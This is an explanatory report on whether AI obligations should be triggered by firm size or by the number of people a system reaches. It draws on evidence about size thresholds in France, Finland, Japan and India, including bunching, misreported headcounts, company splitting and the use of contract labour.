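# Firm size versus affected population as triggers for AI obligations

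## What a regulatory trigger is and what it can measure

Many laws impose duties on only some of the organizations in their field. A factory with five hundred workers may owe them more than a shop with five, and a very large website may owe its visitors more than a small one. Lawmakers set the trigger for such duties by choosing something to measure and the level at which the duties begin. For artificial intelligence (AI), they could measure, among other things, the size of the firm that builds or uses a system or the number of people the system reaches. These two measures often identify the same firms, because big firms tend to have many customers. With software they can differ widely, since a dozen people can write a program that millions use.

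A firm with 12 employees might run a chatbot with five million users, while a manufacturer with 10,000 employees uses an AI tool to score the 40 people a year who apply for its office jobs. If a legislature required firms to test their AI systems for errors and publish the results, a threshold of 50 employees would cover the manufacturer, whose tool affects 40 people a year, and exempt the chatbot company. A threshold of one million people reached in a year would instead cover only the chatbot company.

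Both versions have some justification. The chatbot company may have nobody who could run the tests, and an applicant who is denied a job because of a faulty score is harmed more than a user who gets a bad recipe.

A regulatory trigger is the measured fact that makes a duty apply, which is headcount in one version of this law and people reached in the other. The threshold is the value of the trigger at which the duty begins, here 50 employees or one million people. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. Firm size is a property of the organisation, such as its staff or revenue. The affected population is everyone a system acts on, whether they use it, are subject to its judgments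 or only encounter its output. Reach is the size of that population, counted over a stated period. The period matters because a service that five million people try in a year may reach far fewer in any one month.

Choosing what triggers a duty is separate from choosing what the duty requires. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that a characteristic of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, should trigger rules for the most advanced AI, but they leave open how strict those rules should be.

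### What happens at the line

Some of the cost of complying with a rule, such as reading the law, setting up records and writing the first report, is the same however many people a firm serves. Because of this fixed compliance cost, a threshold can produce a notch, a point where the total cost of complying jumps, so a firm that crosses it by one unit can end up worse off.

Suppose a duty costs every firm that owes it $60,000 a year and begins at the 50th employee. Suppose also that each employee beyond the 49th adds $8,000 a year to profit, for as long as the firm has work for them. Compared with stopping at 49, the firm's position is this:

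| Employees | Extra profit before the duty | Extra profit after the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | $0 | $0 |
| 50 | $8,000 | −$52,000 |
| 53 | $32,000 | −$28,000 |
| 56 | $56,000 | −$4,000 |
| 57 | $64,000 | $4,000 |
| 200 | $1,208,000 | $1,148,000 |

The duty costs as much as the profit from seven and a half employees ($60,000 divided by $8,000), so a firm with 49 employees has to hire eight more, and reach 57, before crossing the threshold raises its profit. A firm with work for 50 to 56 people therefore does better to turn some of it away and stay at 49. The threshold barely affects the hiring decisions of a firm with work for 200 people, and doesn't affect those of a firm with work for 30. If the later recruits add less than $8,000 each, firms avoid a wider range of sizes.

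Bunching is an excess of firms just below a threshold and a shortage just above it. Economists have looked for it in places such as France, where a set of duties begins at 50 employees. Bunching there would mean too many firms with 49 employees and too few with slightly more. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, a review of similar thresholds in tax law, calls the worst part of the gap above the threshold strictly dominated, meaning that anyone there could do better by moving back below it. Some firms remain in the gap, which would be empty in theory, because they miscalculate, cannot shed a worker quickly, or are growing toward 80 employees.

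*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) describes a notch as a break in the level of what people can choose from, and a kink as a break in its slope. If the same law created a kink instead, by charging $1,200 a year for each employee above 49, the firm with work for 53 would pay $4,800, keep the rest of its $32,000 and grow. Lawmakers could remove many notches this way, but not all of them, because Slemrod points out that some requirements can't be divided. A company either files a certain tax schedule or it doesn't. Lawmakers can still add such requirements in steps, each of which is a smaller notch. *Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004) gives the example of access rules under which large buildings need lifts, flashing alarms and Braille signs, medium-sized ones need only the alarms and signs, and very small ones need only the signs.

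Besides turning work away, a firm can stay below a threshold by entity splitting, which means dividing one business into several legal entities that are each under it. A firm of 90 people, for example, becomes two companies of 45 with the same owner. Slemrod gives a similar example from Jerusalem, where the property tax per square metre was higher for flats of more than 120 square metres. He had heard that some people bought two smaller adjoining flats and knocked down the wall between them.

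Outsourcing means moving work or decisions to another firm so that they do not count towards one's own size or duties. A company with 60 employees that hands its customer support to a contractor may have 45 the next day, even though the same people still answer the telephones.

Lawmakers address entity splitting with an aggregation rule, which counts affiliated or commonly controlled firms as one, so the two companies of 45 count as a firm of 90. The rule does little against outsourcing, because the contractor may be a separate business with other owners and clients. Reach triggers also need aggregation, because otherwise the chatbot company could offer its service as six apps with about 830,000 users each, all below the one-million threshold.

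### What the number stands in for

A regulatory trigger can serve as a proxy for harm or for a firm's ability to bear the cost of compliance, and it can limit the regulator's workload. Lawmakers tend to want a single number that serves all three purposes.

Bradford advises measuring harm by whatever increases the benefit of the rule, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or the amount of pollutant for a pollution rule. If that quantity is hard to observe, a proxy that moves closely with it will do. For example, a factory's sales might stand in for its emissions.

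He justifies exempting small cases with a formula that also applies to the number of people reached. Let F be the fixed compliance cost, a the further cost per person and b the harm avoided per person. Applying the rule to N people is worthwhile when bN is greater than F + aN, or N is greater than F ÷ (b − a). Suppose testing a chatbot costs $60,000 plus $1 per user, and prevents $4 of harm per user. The break-even point is then 20,000 users, and the chatbot company is far above it. Suppose checking the hiring tool costs the same $60,000 plus $500 per applicant, but prevents $2,500 of harm per applicant, because losing a job is a serious harm. The break-even point is then only 30 applicants, and the manufacturer, with 40, is above it too. These figures are made up, but they show that a count of people reached leaves out how much harm each person could suffer.

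Some harms grow mainly with the number of users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research service, gives the example of a language model with a political slant. One slanted answer hardly matters, but slanted answers to millions of users might shift public debate, even if the model is not especially capable. By contrast, a model that helps with cyberattacks can cause harm through a single determined user.

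The usual defence of size exemptions is that complying costs too much relative to a small firm's sales, as Gourio and Roys (2014) put it in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*. A duty that costs $60,000 to meet comes to $5,000 per employee at the chatbot company and $6 per employee at the manufacturer. This defence does not address which firms cause harm. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, warns that small firms may cause an outsized share of the harm because they are exempt, and that the exemption also draws harmful activity towards them. He adds that fines and lawsuits may work poorly against firms with little money to lose.

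A trigger affects the regulator's workload. An agency with 20 inspectors cannot watch 50,000 firms, and part of the expense of supervising a firm is the same whatever its size. The workload can also change when the threshold does not. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) argues that if a law is triggered by the computing power used to train a model, a fixed threshold covers more models every year, and the yearly increase itself grows. Exemptions add work too because, as Bradford notes, the agency has to police the exemption as well as the rule.

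These jobs conflict for the chatbot company, because its five million users are a reason to cover it and its 12 employees are a reason to exempt it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a trigger based on the purpose of the law, using headcount or revenue if the aim is to protect young companies and a measure of impact if the aim is to monitor systems that could cause large-scale harm.

### Measures of the organisation

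Headcount is easy to understand, and a firm knows its headcount before it builds anything. But headcount excludes contractors and doesn't reflect how much a small team can do with software. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, could look small by headcount, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how influential a small entity's model can be. They also noted the opposite error, in which the test covers huge companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. The invented manufacturer is one such company.

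Revenue is a closer measure of ability to pay, but it misses free services funded by investors and can overstate the means of a business with high revenue and low profit. Assets are a good measure for banks, whose business consists largely of what is on their balance sheets, but a poor one for software firms, because a trained model may hardly appear in the accounts.

Spending on AI research, the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, avoids the trouble with manufacturers because it measures only the part of the company that matters for AI. It picks out the few firms at the front of the field. It misses any firm that buys a finished system and uses it on the public, and it needs rules about which spending counts as AI research. (Ball and Ramakrishnan offer it only for the most advanced systems, and set aside narrower ones such as software that processes insurance claims.)

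### Measures of the people reached

The number of registered users is the simplest count, and the company already has it. It includes people who signed up once and never came back, and it omits those who use a service without an account. Monthly active users, which the EU uses for its threshold of 45 million for very large online platforms, excludes dormant accounts but requires a definition of "active". Röttger and colleagues would count users who send more than a set number of requests in a given period, with that number above one to exclude people who try the service only once. They would count people without accounts by IP address, which is less accurate because one person may use several.

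Counting users is harder when a company reaches a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The model's host sees one customer, but that customer may run an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues would therefore have whoever runs the app also report how many users it has. They accept that this would count some people twice.

User counts of any kind leave out the people a system judges. The manufacturer's hiring tool has perhaps three users, all in the personnel department, and the 40 applicants never touch it. For such a system, the sensible measure is the number of people subject to its decisions. The employer can count them easily, but the company that sold the tool may not know the number.

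Other people are exposed to an AI system without using it, for example by reading a machine-written article or walking past a camera. The EU's AI Act defines one such case, remote biometric identification, as identifying people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. A station with such cameras may have two guards as users and 100,000 passengers as its affected population.

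Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact directly with a model in their definition of reach, which excludes exposure and automated decisions. They argue that otherwise every internet user would fall within reach of the major models. Their definition seems right for sorting general-purpose models, but it would give a figure close to zero for the cameras or the hiring tool.

A firm knows its headcount and budget before it trains a model, but it learns its reach, however measured, only after launch. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a duty about training data cannot sensibly depend on a number that arrives after training is over. They also ask whether outsiders can check the figure, and the company that runs the service generally holds the usage records.

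### Developers and deployers

A trigger also depends on whose size and whose users the law counts. The developer is the organisation that builds an AI model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses a system in its own activity, for example to choose job applicants. EU law calls the developer the "provider". *Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines a provider as anyone who develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. People who chat with the invented chatbot at home are therefore users but not deployers.

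The manufacturer is a deployer if it buys its hiring tool from a software company. The chatbot company is a developer, but it may well have built its product on a much larger firm's model. In that case the five million people count towards the reach of both the chatbot and the model, whose reach is the sum over all the products built on it. A reach trigger could apply to either company, depending on whether the law regulates systems or models.

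Outsourcing makes the roles even less clear. If the manufacturer commissions a hiring tool from a contractor and puts it into service under its own name, the words "has developed" may make it a provider, with a provider's duties. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies a need for careful interpretation of how much control over the outsourced work makes the client the provider.

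## France: duties that begin at 50 employees

France attaches a large group of labour duties to one headcount, 50 employees, which makes it a good place to measure what a size threshold does. In the years that economists have studied, roughly 1994 to 2015, a firm that reached 50 had to set up a works council, an elected staff committee with a mostly advisory role, and give it a room, paid hours for its members and a budget of 0.2% of payroll. It also had to form a health and safety committee, accept a union representative if the workers wanted one, share profits with its staff and send the authorities a monthly report on its employment contracts. Its training levy rose from 0.9% to 1.5% of payroll. If it dismissed ten or more people for economic reasons, it had to follow a special legal procedure. (After 2017 France merged the works council with other staff bodies.)

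The number of French firms drops sharply at 50 employees. In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys pooled tax records from 1994 to 2000 and counted 9,916 cases of a firm with 49 employees, 4,140 with 50 and 3,097 with 51. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size. A year later, 34% of them still had 49 employees, while 17% of firms with 40 employees and 11% of firms with 59 had not changed size.

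### From the size distribution to a cost

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of the duties from this shape. In many countries, a plot of the number of firms of each size against size, with both axes on a logarithmic scale, is close to a straight line. The paper assumes that France would follow an unbroken line without the duties.

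They then suppose that every firm above 49 employees bears an extra cost, with a fixed part and a part that grows with each worker. Both parts lead some managers to stop at 49, which produces a spike there and a gap just above it. The fixed part has little other effect, because it doesn't make hiring another worker more expensive for a firm that already pays it. The cost per worker makes every firm beyond the gap smaller than it would have been. The straight line therefore resumes after the gap at a lower level, parallel to the old one, and they can infer the cost per worker from the size of the drop.

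The formula T = τ^(−(β−1)/(1−θ)) converts the drop in the line into a labour cost. T is the height of the lower line as a share of the old one, and τ is the cost of labour with the duties divided by its cost without them. β is the slope of the line, about 1.8 in France, and θ describes how quickly returns diminish as a manager takes on more workers. With θ at 0.8, a value from earlier research, the exponent is −4, and a line about 9% lower corresponds to labour that costs 2.3% more. This is the main estimate. Setting θ to 0.5 gave 5.9%, and setting it to 0.9 gave 0.7%. The result therefore depends heavily on θ, which can't be estimated from the size distribution.

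Garicano and colleagues use data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, and their main estimate comes from manufacturers in 2000. Oddly, the fixed part of the cost is estimated to be negative, at about −0.94 of a worker's yearly wage, so the duties cost a firm with 50 employees only about a fifth of one yearly wage in total (50 × 0.023 − 0.941). They suggest that the reporting duties push firms to keep better records, which saves them some money. The negative estimate could also mean that the model fits poorly near the 50-employee threshold.

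The economic loss depends on how far wages can fall. If they can fall freely, workers absorb much of the cost in lower pay, and the loss is 1.3% of GDP. Nearly all of that is the compliance cost, which Garicano and colleagues count as waste because wages don't drop past 50 employees, which suggests that workers don't value the councils and committees. The output lost because people work in the wrong firms is only 0.02%. If wages fall only 70% as far, which they think is realistic given France's minimum wage and strong unions, about 140,000 jobs disappear and the loss reaches 3.4% of GDP. Small firms gain either way, since they pay the lower wages and escape the duties. In the first version of the paper, Garicano, LeLarge and Van Reenen (2013) put the labour cost at 1.3%, and the losses at under 1% of GDP with flexible wages and over 5% with rigid ones.

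### A cost that firms pay mostly once

Some firms have exactly 50 employees, which is hard to explain if the duties cost a lot every year. Gourio and Roys concluded that most of the cost comes once, when a manager first has to learn the rules, hire advisers and organise the committees. A firm that has already paid it has little reason to stay below 50 employees later.

They tested this by looking only at firms that had previously had more than 55 employees. The full data include 2.4 times as many firms with 49 employees as with 50, but among these firms the ratio is only 1.5. They estimate that the duties impose a one-off cost of about one worker's yearly wage and a continuing cost of 0.04% of payroll. Removing the duties would raise output by 0.27% if the number of firms stayed the same, and by 0.02% to 0.03%, net of the cost of starting firms, if new firms could enter freely.

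The two teams nearly agree on the cost of misallocated workers, about 0.02% of output. They disagree about the continuing cost, partly because Gourio and Roys fit their model mainly to the shape of the distribution close to 50 employees, whereas Garicano and colleagues fit theirs to firms of 10 to 1,000. Firm sizes deviate from a straight line even in countries with no such duties, and Gourio and Roys suspect that some of this deviation is wrongly counted as a cost in the other model. The estimates also differ because Garicano and colleagues count the whole continuing cost as waste.

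The last reason is rigid wages. Gourio and Roys reproduced the large loss in the 2013 paper with simple arithmetic. If employers cut jobs by 5% for each 1% rise in labour costs, a 1.3% rise for 70% of workers removes about 4.5% of jobs and 3.6% of output. Gourio and Roys doubt that employment is so sensitive, because the same arithmetic would apply to any payroll tax, and French labour taxes exceed 40%.

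Garicano and colleagues replied in 2016 that firms still cluster at 49 employees even if they had 50 or more at some point in the past five years, which they shouldn't if the cost of crossing the threshold were purely one-off. But Gourio and Roys had also found a smaller spike among such firms, which is why their model includes a small continuing cost.

In Gourio and Roys's model, making every French firm bear the duties would cut output by 2.5% and the number of firms by 7.9%. A threshold that distorts growth can still do much less economic harm than having no exemption. Moving the threshold from 50 to 75 employees would achieve only about a fifth of the gain from abolishing the duties.

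### Firms that only report 49

Both estimates assume that a firm in the tax records with 49 employees really has 49. Employers enter that headcount on the tax form themselves, but for social security they must file the dates, hours and pay of each worker. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, used these social security files to rebuild the headcount for 2002 to 2015. They applied the same definition as the tax form, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

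Many firms report a headcount that differs from the rebuilt one through rounding or carelessness, even when their size is far from 50. But the share that report too few workers rises from about 50% to about 70% as the rebuilt headcount approaches 50. The share that report exactly one worker too few jumps at a rebuilt headcount of 50, the share that report two too few jumps at 51, and the pattern continues until firms are leaving out more than 20 people. In each case, the omission brings the reported total to 49.

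If the tax figures were right and errors in the social security files merely blurred a real spike, some firms that truly have 49 employees would appear in the files with 48, and apparent over-reporting by one would jump at that size. Askenazy and colleagues looked for such a jump and found none.

Employers can do this because almost nobody checks. The figure on the tax form generally doesn't affect the tax bill, so a false one brings no fine, and the national statistics office has described it as unverified and of average quality. The labour law instead counts full-time equivalents, which workers and outside unions can't calculate because they can't see the necessary contract details. They can see the declared figure, which becomes public when a firm files its accounts with the commercial court. Among firms with a single site, the share with a works council jumps from about 25% to 60% when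 the declared headcount reaches 50. There is no such jump when the reconstructed full-time-equivalent count reaches 50, although the law uses that count.

In June 2017, France's highest civil court decided a dispute over profit-sharing for 2005. For November 2004, the employer's auditor had counted 49.98 workers and the works council's auditor 50.31. The workers won because the court accepted the works council's counts for November 2004, January 2005 and March 2005, all of which were at least 50.

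This weakens the spike as evidence that firms stay small. It also casts doubt on some of the supporting evidence, such as both earlier papers' finding that firms with 49 employees look unusually productive. If a firm with 52 workers declares 49, its output per declared worker is 6% too high. When Askenazy and colleagues divided value added by the rebuilt workforce, they found no difference in productivity between firms that declared just under 50 workers and those that declared just over.

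The 2.3% estimate isn't necessarily wrong, because it depends more on the lower line beyond 50 than on the spike. Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting, but argued that workers are hard to hide, that France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, and that the lower line also appears in social security data. Askenazy and colleagues see no break in their rebuilt data, but they judge this from histograms of firms with 30 to 70 employees, where a 9% drop spread over several sizes would be easy to miss. They offer no other estimate of the total cost, and they accept that managers who cheat to avoid the duties must find them costly.

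The paper does compare profits directly. Firms that declare 50 or more employees earn about €1,100 less per employee than firms that declare 40 to 49, or about €55,000 a year for a firm with 50 employees. The paper attributes €40,000 of this to profit-sharing and works councils. That looks too high, because it puts the council's budget at €29,000, while 0.2% of payroll for 50 people at the wages it reports is about €2,900. With that correction, the two duties explain about €30,000. Much of this goes to the workers, so it is a loss to the owners but not necessarily to the economy.

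### Innovation just below the line

Duties that begin at 50 employees might also discourage a smaller firm from developing something new, because success would make it grow towards the threshold. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, followed 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007 and matched them to patents. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees, and then rises more slowly.

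Firms above and below 50 employees may differ in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at firms whose export markets happened to grow. A larger market normally leads a firm to patent more, but this effect was much weaker for firms just under 50 employees.

They then fitted a model in which the duties act as a tax on the profits of firms above the line. A firm expands by inventing products, and one more product can push it over the line, which makes the tax apply to all its products. With their estimated tax of 2.6% and their baseline values for the rest of the model, a firm one product short of the line innovates about 60% less per product than a small firm, and a firm above the line innovates about 5% less.

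Across the economy, innovation falls by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The harm to living standards is equivalent to losing at least 2.2% of consumption. In a draft that put the fall in innovation slightly lower, Aghion and colleagues attributed four-fifths of it to less innovation within each firm, and the rest to smaller firms and fewer new ones. The effect is confined to minor inventions, and firms just under 50 employees were no less likely to produce radical ones, presumably because a big success takes them far enough past the threshold to justify the cost of the added duties.

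Only 4,084 of the firms ever filed a patent, so the dip is based on a small group. The headcounts also come from the tax forms. Under-reporting probably doesn't create the dip by itself, since it means larger firms, which patent more, are counted in the group at 49. But it makes it harder to tell which firms are holding back, and the 2.2% is uncertain for the same reason.

### How missed growth accumulates

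Counting the firms clustered at 49 employees would understate the threshold's effect even if every firm reported its headcount honestly. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026) explain in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* that a firm that holds back its growth this year starts next year from a smaller base, so the shortfall carries forward.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 200 are large and 800 are small. Each year 2% of the small firms become large and 8% of the large ones become small, so 16 firms move in each direction and the totals stay constant. A new duty on large firms then deters a quarter of the small firms that would otherwise have become large each year. After one year there are four fewer large firms, but the gap widens every year until the number of large firms settles at about 158. Many of the missing 42 would by then have been well above the threshold.

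Jysmä and colleagues tested their theory on a Finnish payroll tax. From 1973 to 2009, firms whose annual depreciation on equipment and buildings exceeded €50,500 paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher. During that time there were 18% fewer firms above the threshold than there would otherwise have been, and the shortfall extended to firms with more than eight times the threshold amount. The rule also cut employment in the affected firms by about 10%. Using only data from before the repeal, the researchers predicted the size distribution without the threshold, and the distribution after the repeal closely matched their prediction.

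This is a different tax in a different country, but it bears on the French estimates. In the Finnish model, a barrier to growth lowers the whole line above the threshold by the same proportion, even if firms far above it pay nothing extra. Garicano and colleagues take a lower parallel line as a sign of a continuing cost per worker. If about 9% of the French firms that would have crossed 50 employees held back each time, the result would look the same. A one-off cost like the one Gourio and Roys estimate could therefore do lasting damage that would not show up in a comparison of firms with 49 and 50 employees.

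### Waiting several years before the duties apply

France has long tried to avoid imposing the duties on firms that reach 50 employees only briefly. In 2015 a firm had to elect a works council if it had reached 50 employees in any 12 months of the previous three years, and it owed profit-sharing if it had done so during six months of its financial year.

The PACTE law of 22 May 2019 went much further. As enacted, it counts a firm as having crossed many of the thresholds only after five consecutive calendar years at or above them, and one calendar year below restarts the count. The works council threshold is an exception and requires only 12 consecutive months. Askenazy and colleagues note that supporters of the change cited high estimates of the cost of the duties, including those of Garicano and colleagues.

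In effect, the law openly allows what some firms were already doing on their tax forms. Askenazy and colleagues followed firms that had 50 to 54 employees but declared fewer than 50. Most of them had been growing fast, and ten years later they were almost as likely to declare 50 or more as firms that had declared their size accurately from the start.

The delay most helps firms that hover around 50 employees, because they may never owe the delayed duties. A firm that grows steadily will eventually owe them, and at an interest rate of 5%, a five-year wait reduces the burden of a one-off cost by only about 22%. The rule also encourages a new kind of avoidance. A firm with work for 53 people could employ them all for four years, drop to 49 for the fifth, and then repeat the cycle, losing the profit from the four extra workers in one year out of five.

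None of the French estimates uses data from after 2015, so they can't show whether the law has worked. The real test is how firms behave when the delayed duties begin, which for a firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 and stayed there would be 2025. Its workers go without mandatory profit-sharing for those five years. Based on the jump that Askenazy and colleagues found at 50 employees, this costs each worker about €400 a year on average.

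## Japan and India: splitting firms and hiring through contractors

A French firm can stay below a size threshold by stopping at 49 employees or declaring only 49. Owners can also keep all of their business but divide it among several companies, or have another firm employ part of the workforce. Economists have measured this kind of splitting in Japan, where a tax break ended at a certain level of sales, and outsourcing in India, where large plants needed the government's permission to dismiss workers. In the United States, a duty to provide health insurance gave employers a reason to stay small and to shorten working hours.

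### Splitting companies to keep a tax break

Japan introduced a value-added tax of 3% in April 1989. A company adds 3% to its prices and sends the government that amount minus the tax it has paid on its own purchases. To win the support of small businesses, the government let companies with sales of up to 500 million yen a year (about $3.3 million) use a simpler method. They could assume that purchases made up 80% of their sales, or 90% for wholesalers, so most owed 3% of the remaining 20%, which is 0.6% of sales. About 97% of businesses qualified, though they made only 19% of all sales.

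The simpler method was also a hidden subsidy. Suppose a company sells 500 million yen of goods and its actual purchases are 65% of that. It collects 15 million yen in tax from its customers, pays 9.75 million on its purchases and owes the government 3 million, so it keeps 2.25 million yen, or about $15,000 a year. In general, the benefit is 3% × sales × (v − 20%), where v is the company's value added as a share of sales. An average real estate company at the threshold gained 3.84 million yen a year, while an average retailer gained only 0.21 million.

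Companies with sales above 500 million yen lost the whole benefit. A company with sales of a billion yen could therefore split into two companies with sales of 500 million yen each, which would together keep 4.5 million yen a year without losing any customers.

Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, studied whether large corporate groups took advantage of this. Onji's 2006 draft describes a trucking group called S-Line. In November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house, the group founded a company with the same address, telephone number and representative as an existing subsidiary. The two had combined sales of 529 million yen, which would have put a single company 29 million over the threshold. The group founded another company in 1990 and merged it back in 1994, after the government had reduced the benefit. Onji estimates that the three companies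 gained 14 million yen between 1989 and 1991.

To estimate how common this was, Onji compared the 1988 and 1990 sales of listed companies and their Japanese subsidiaries, using a survey of about 14,800 corporations a year. He reweighted the 1990 companies to match the 1988 mix of industries, ages and other characteristics. The share with sales between 400 and 500 million yen rose by 8.7%, and the share between 500 million and 1 billion yen fell by 5%. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when the threshold was no longer at 500 million yen, showed no significant shift.

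A cluster below the threshold doesn't prove that companies split, because they could also have turned customers away or moved sales on paper to a sister company. But a group that splits a company creates a new, small subsidiary. Onji therefore examined 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. Japan's economy was booming when the tax began, and a boom produces more new companies of every size, so he looked at the share of new subsidiaries that were small.

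That share was about 7 percentage points higher in the two years after the tax began than in the years before anyone expected it, allowing for industry, growth, prices and the size of the parent. By this estimate, the tax accounts for 10.7% to 12.7% of the subsidiaries founded between July 1988 and March 1991. The effect peaked 8 to 16 months after the tax began and was fading by late 1990, probably because groups had separated the easiest parts of their business first. The government did not cut the benefit until October 1991.

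Some results fit the explanation less well. The sales distribution did not shift more in industries where the benefit was larger, which Onji suggests may be because those businesses are harder to divide. Among large parent companies, the founding of small subsidiaries did not change significantly. The survey recorded each new subsidiary's sales two to four years after its founding, so some that count as small may have grown less than planned.

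Splitting was common but cost the government little. The simpler method gave companies about 669 billion yen ($4.5 billion) in 1990, or 14.5% of what the tax raised. Splitting accounted for 22 billion yen of that, or 3.4%, and most of the rest went to companies that were small without splitting. Among transport subsidiaries, splitting's share was 23%, apparently because a manufacturer or retailer can move its lorries into a separate company without disrupting the rest of the business. No owner would spend more on running an extra company than it saves in tax, so the waste from splitting can't exceed 22 billion yen, and Onji's rough estimate is half that. These totals are extrapolated from groups with a listed parent, but most Japanese companies belong to no group, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

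Companies may also have valued the simpler paperwork. In *Are SMEs Avoiding Compliance Costs?*, Suzuki and Kawakubo (2021) used census data on Japanese manufacturers covering the tax's introduction and later reforms. They attributed most of the response near the thresholds to compliance costs.

When a firm splits to get a tax break, the government loses revenue, but when it splits to avoid a duty that protects people, those people lose the protection. If a French firm with 90 employees became two firms of 45, its workers would lose their right to a works council while doing the same jobs in the same building.

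### Counting related companies as one

Japan's tax law had an aggregation rule, but it was easy to avoid. According to Onji, it applied only if the parent had paid for the new company's shares with assets such as vehicles instead of cash, and related parties held most of the shares. Even then, a new company in a different industry from its parent counted separately in later years. The rule didn't cover unincorporated businesses.

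The European Commission's 2003 recommendation on small and medium-sized enterprises, whose definition many EU laws borrow, is much stricter. To qualify, an enterprise must have fewer than 250 staff and stay within limits on turnover or assets. Two companies are "linked enterprises" if one of them

- holds most of the voting rights in the other,
- can appoint or remove most of its board,
- has a dominant influence over it through a contract or its articles of association, or
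- controls most of the votes through an agreement with other shareholders.

Linked companies must add together all their staff, turnover and assets. If one company owns 25% to 50% of another, it adds the same percentage of the other's figures. A company with 200 employees that owns 60% of a firm with 100 therefore has a headcount of 300 and doesn't qualify. If it owned 30% of that firm, its headcount would be 230 and it would qualify.

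The recommendation also links companies through a person who controls both, but only if they operate in the same market or neighbouring ones. Two 45-person software companies with the same owner count as 90 people, whereas a software company and a bakery with the same owner count separately.

The United Kingdom gives its tax authority, HMRC, a more flexible power. A business must register for value-added tax once its taxable sales exceed £90,000 in 12 months. Under the Value Added Tax Act 1994, HMRC can direct that several people or companies count as one if they have artificially separated a single business. It considers the financial, economic and organisational links between them. A typical example is a pub in which one spouse sells the drinks and the other sells the meals. HMRC doesn't have to prove that the business was split to avoid tax, but its direction can't apply to the past, so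 the owners keep any tax they saved before the direction.

A company can work out for itself whether it meets the EU test, without an official's decision. But a test based on voting rights could easily miss the couple in the pub, who may own no shares in each other's business. The British power covers such cases, but each one requires an investigation.

Both approaches can fail when control is hard to prove. An owner may put the second company in a cousin's or friend's name, and an outsider would have to find the private arrangement behind it. S-Line held less than half of the voting shares in its new company, though the two companies had the same representative.

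Franchises complicate size thresholds even when no firm is hiding its size. A restaurant chain with 500 branches may consist of 500 independent firms with 30 employees each, all using the same menu, training and software. Under the EU definition, a franchise contract links the firms only if it gives the franchisor one of the listed forms of control, and an ordinary contract may not. Whether to count the restaurants as one business or 500 depends on the purpose of the law. Each owner has the budget of a small firm, but a decision by the chain affects the customers and staff of all 500.

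Contractors escape aggregation more completely. For instance, a company whose AI software screens job applicants for hundreds of small employers doesn't belong to any of them.

### India's contract workers

India's Industrial Disputes Act of 1947 made it hard for large manufacturing plants to shrink. Under amendments from 1976 and 1982, a plant with more than 100 workers needed the government's permission to dismiss workers or close, and employers who did so without permission risked a fine and prison. Some states lowered the threshold to 50. Severance pay was modest, at 15 days' pay for each year of service. The larger burden was that a plant that hired in a good year might be unable to cut those jobs in a bad one.

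These rules protected only the plant's permanent employees. A plant that hired workers through a staffing company could send them back without dismissing anyone. Parliament had tried to limit this practice in 1970 with a law that restricted contract workers to temporary or peripheral tasks and let the government ban them from a plant's core work. But the law did not specify what would happen to the contract workers after a ban. If the plant had to hire them all permanently, relying on contractors was a serious risk.

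In 2001 the Supreme Court removed most of that risk when it ruled, in a case involving the Steel Authority of India, that a plant did not automatically have to give contract workers permanent jobs after a ban on contract labor.

In *Contract Labor and Establishment Growth in India*, Bertrand, Hsieh and Tsivanidis (2025) used the government's annual survey of factories to show that the share of contract workers rose from 21% to 40% between 2000 and 2015 in plants with more than 100 workers, but only from 14% to 17% in plants with fewer than 50. Much of the contract work was core work. In 2018 contract and permanent workers had the same most common occupations, with machine workers at the top of both lists.

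Large plants also grew. A manufacturing plant larger than 95% of all others had about 55% more workers in 2013 than its counterpart in 1998. Service businesses, which the dismissal rules for large plants didn't cover, showed no comparable change.

India's economy changed in many ways over these years, so Bertrand and colleagues also compared districts. Plants can hire contract workers more easily when staffing firms are nearby. After 2001, plants' average size and use of contract workers both increased more in districts close to places where staffing firms already operated in 1990. Output per worker also fell more in these districts, as expected if plants no longer held back from hiring, but that estimate is imprecise. After 2001, plants with many contract workers also cut more jobs when poor rains hurt the local economy.

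The ruling wasn't the only cause. Plants with more than 50 workers had already begun to use more contract labour in the 1990s, when some states relaxed their rules, and the trend sped up after 2001.

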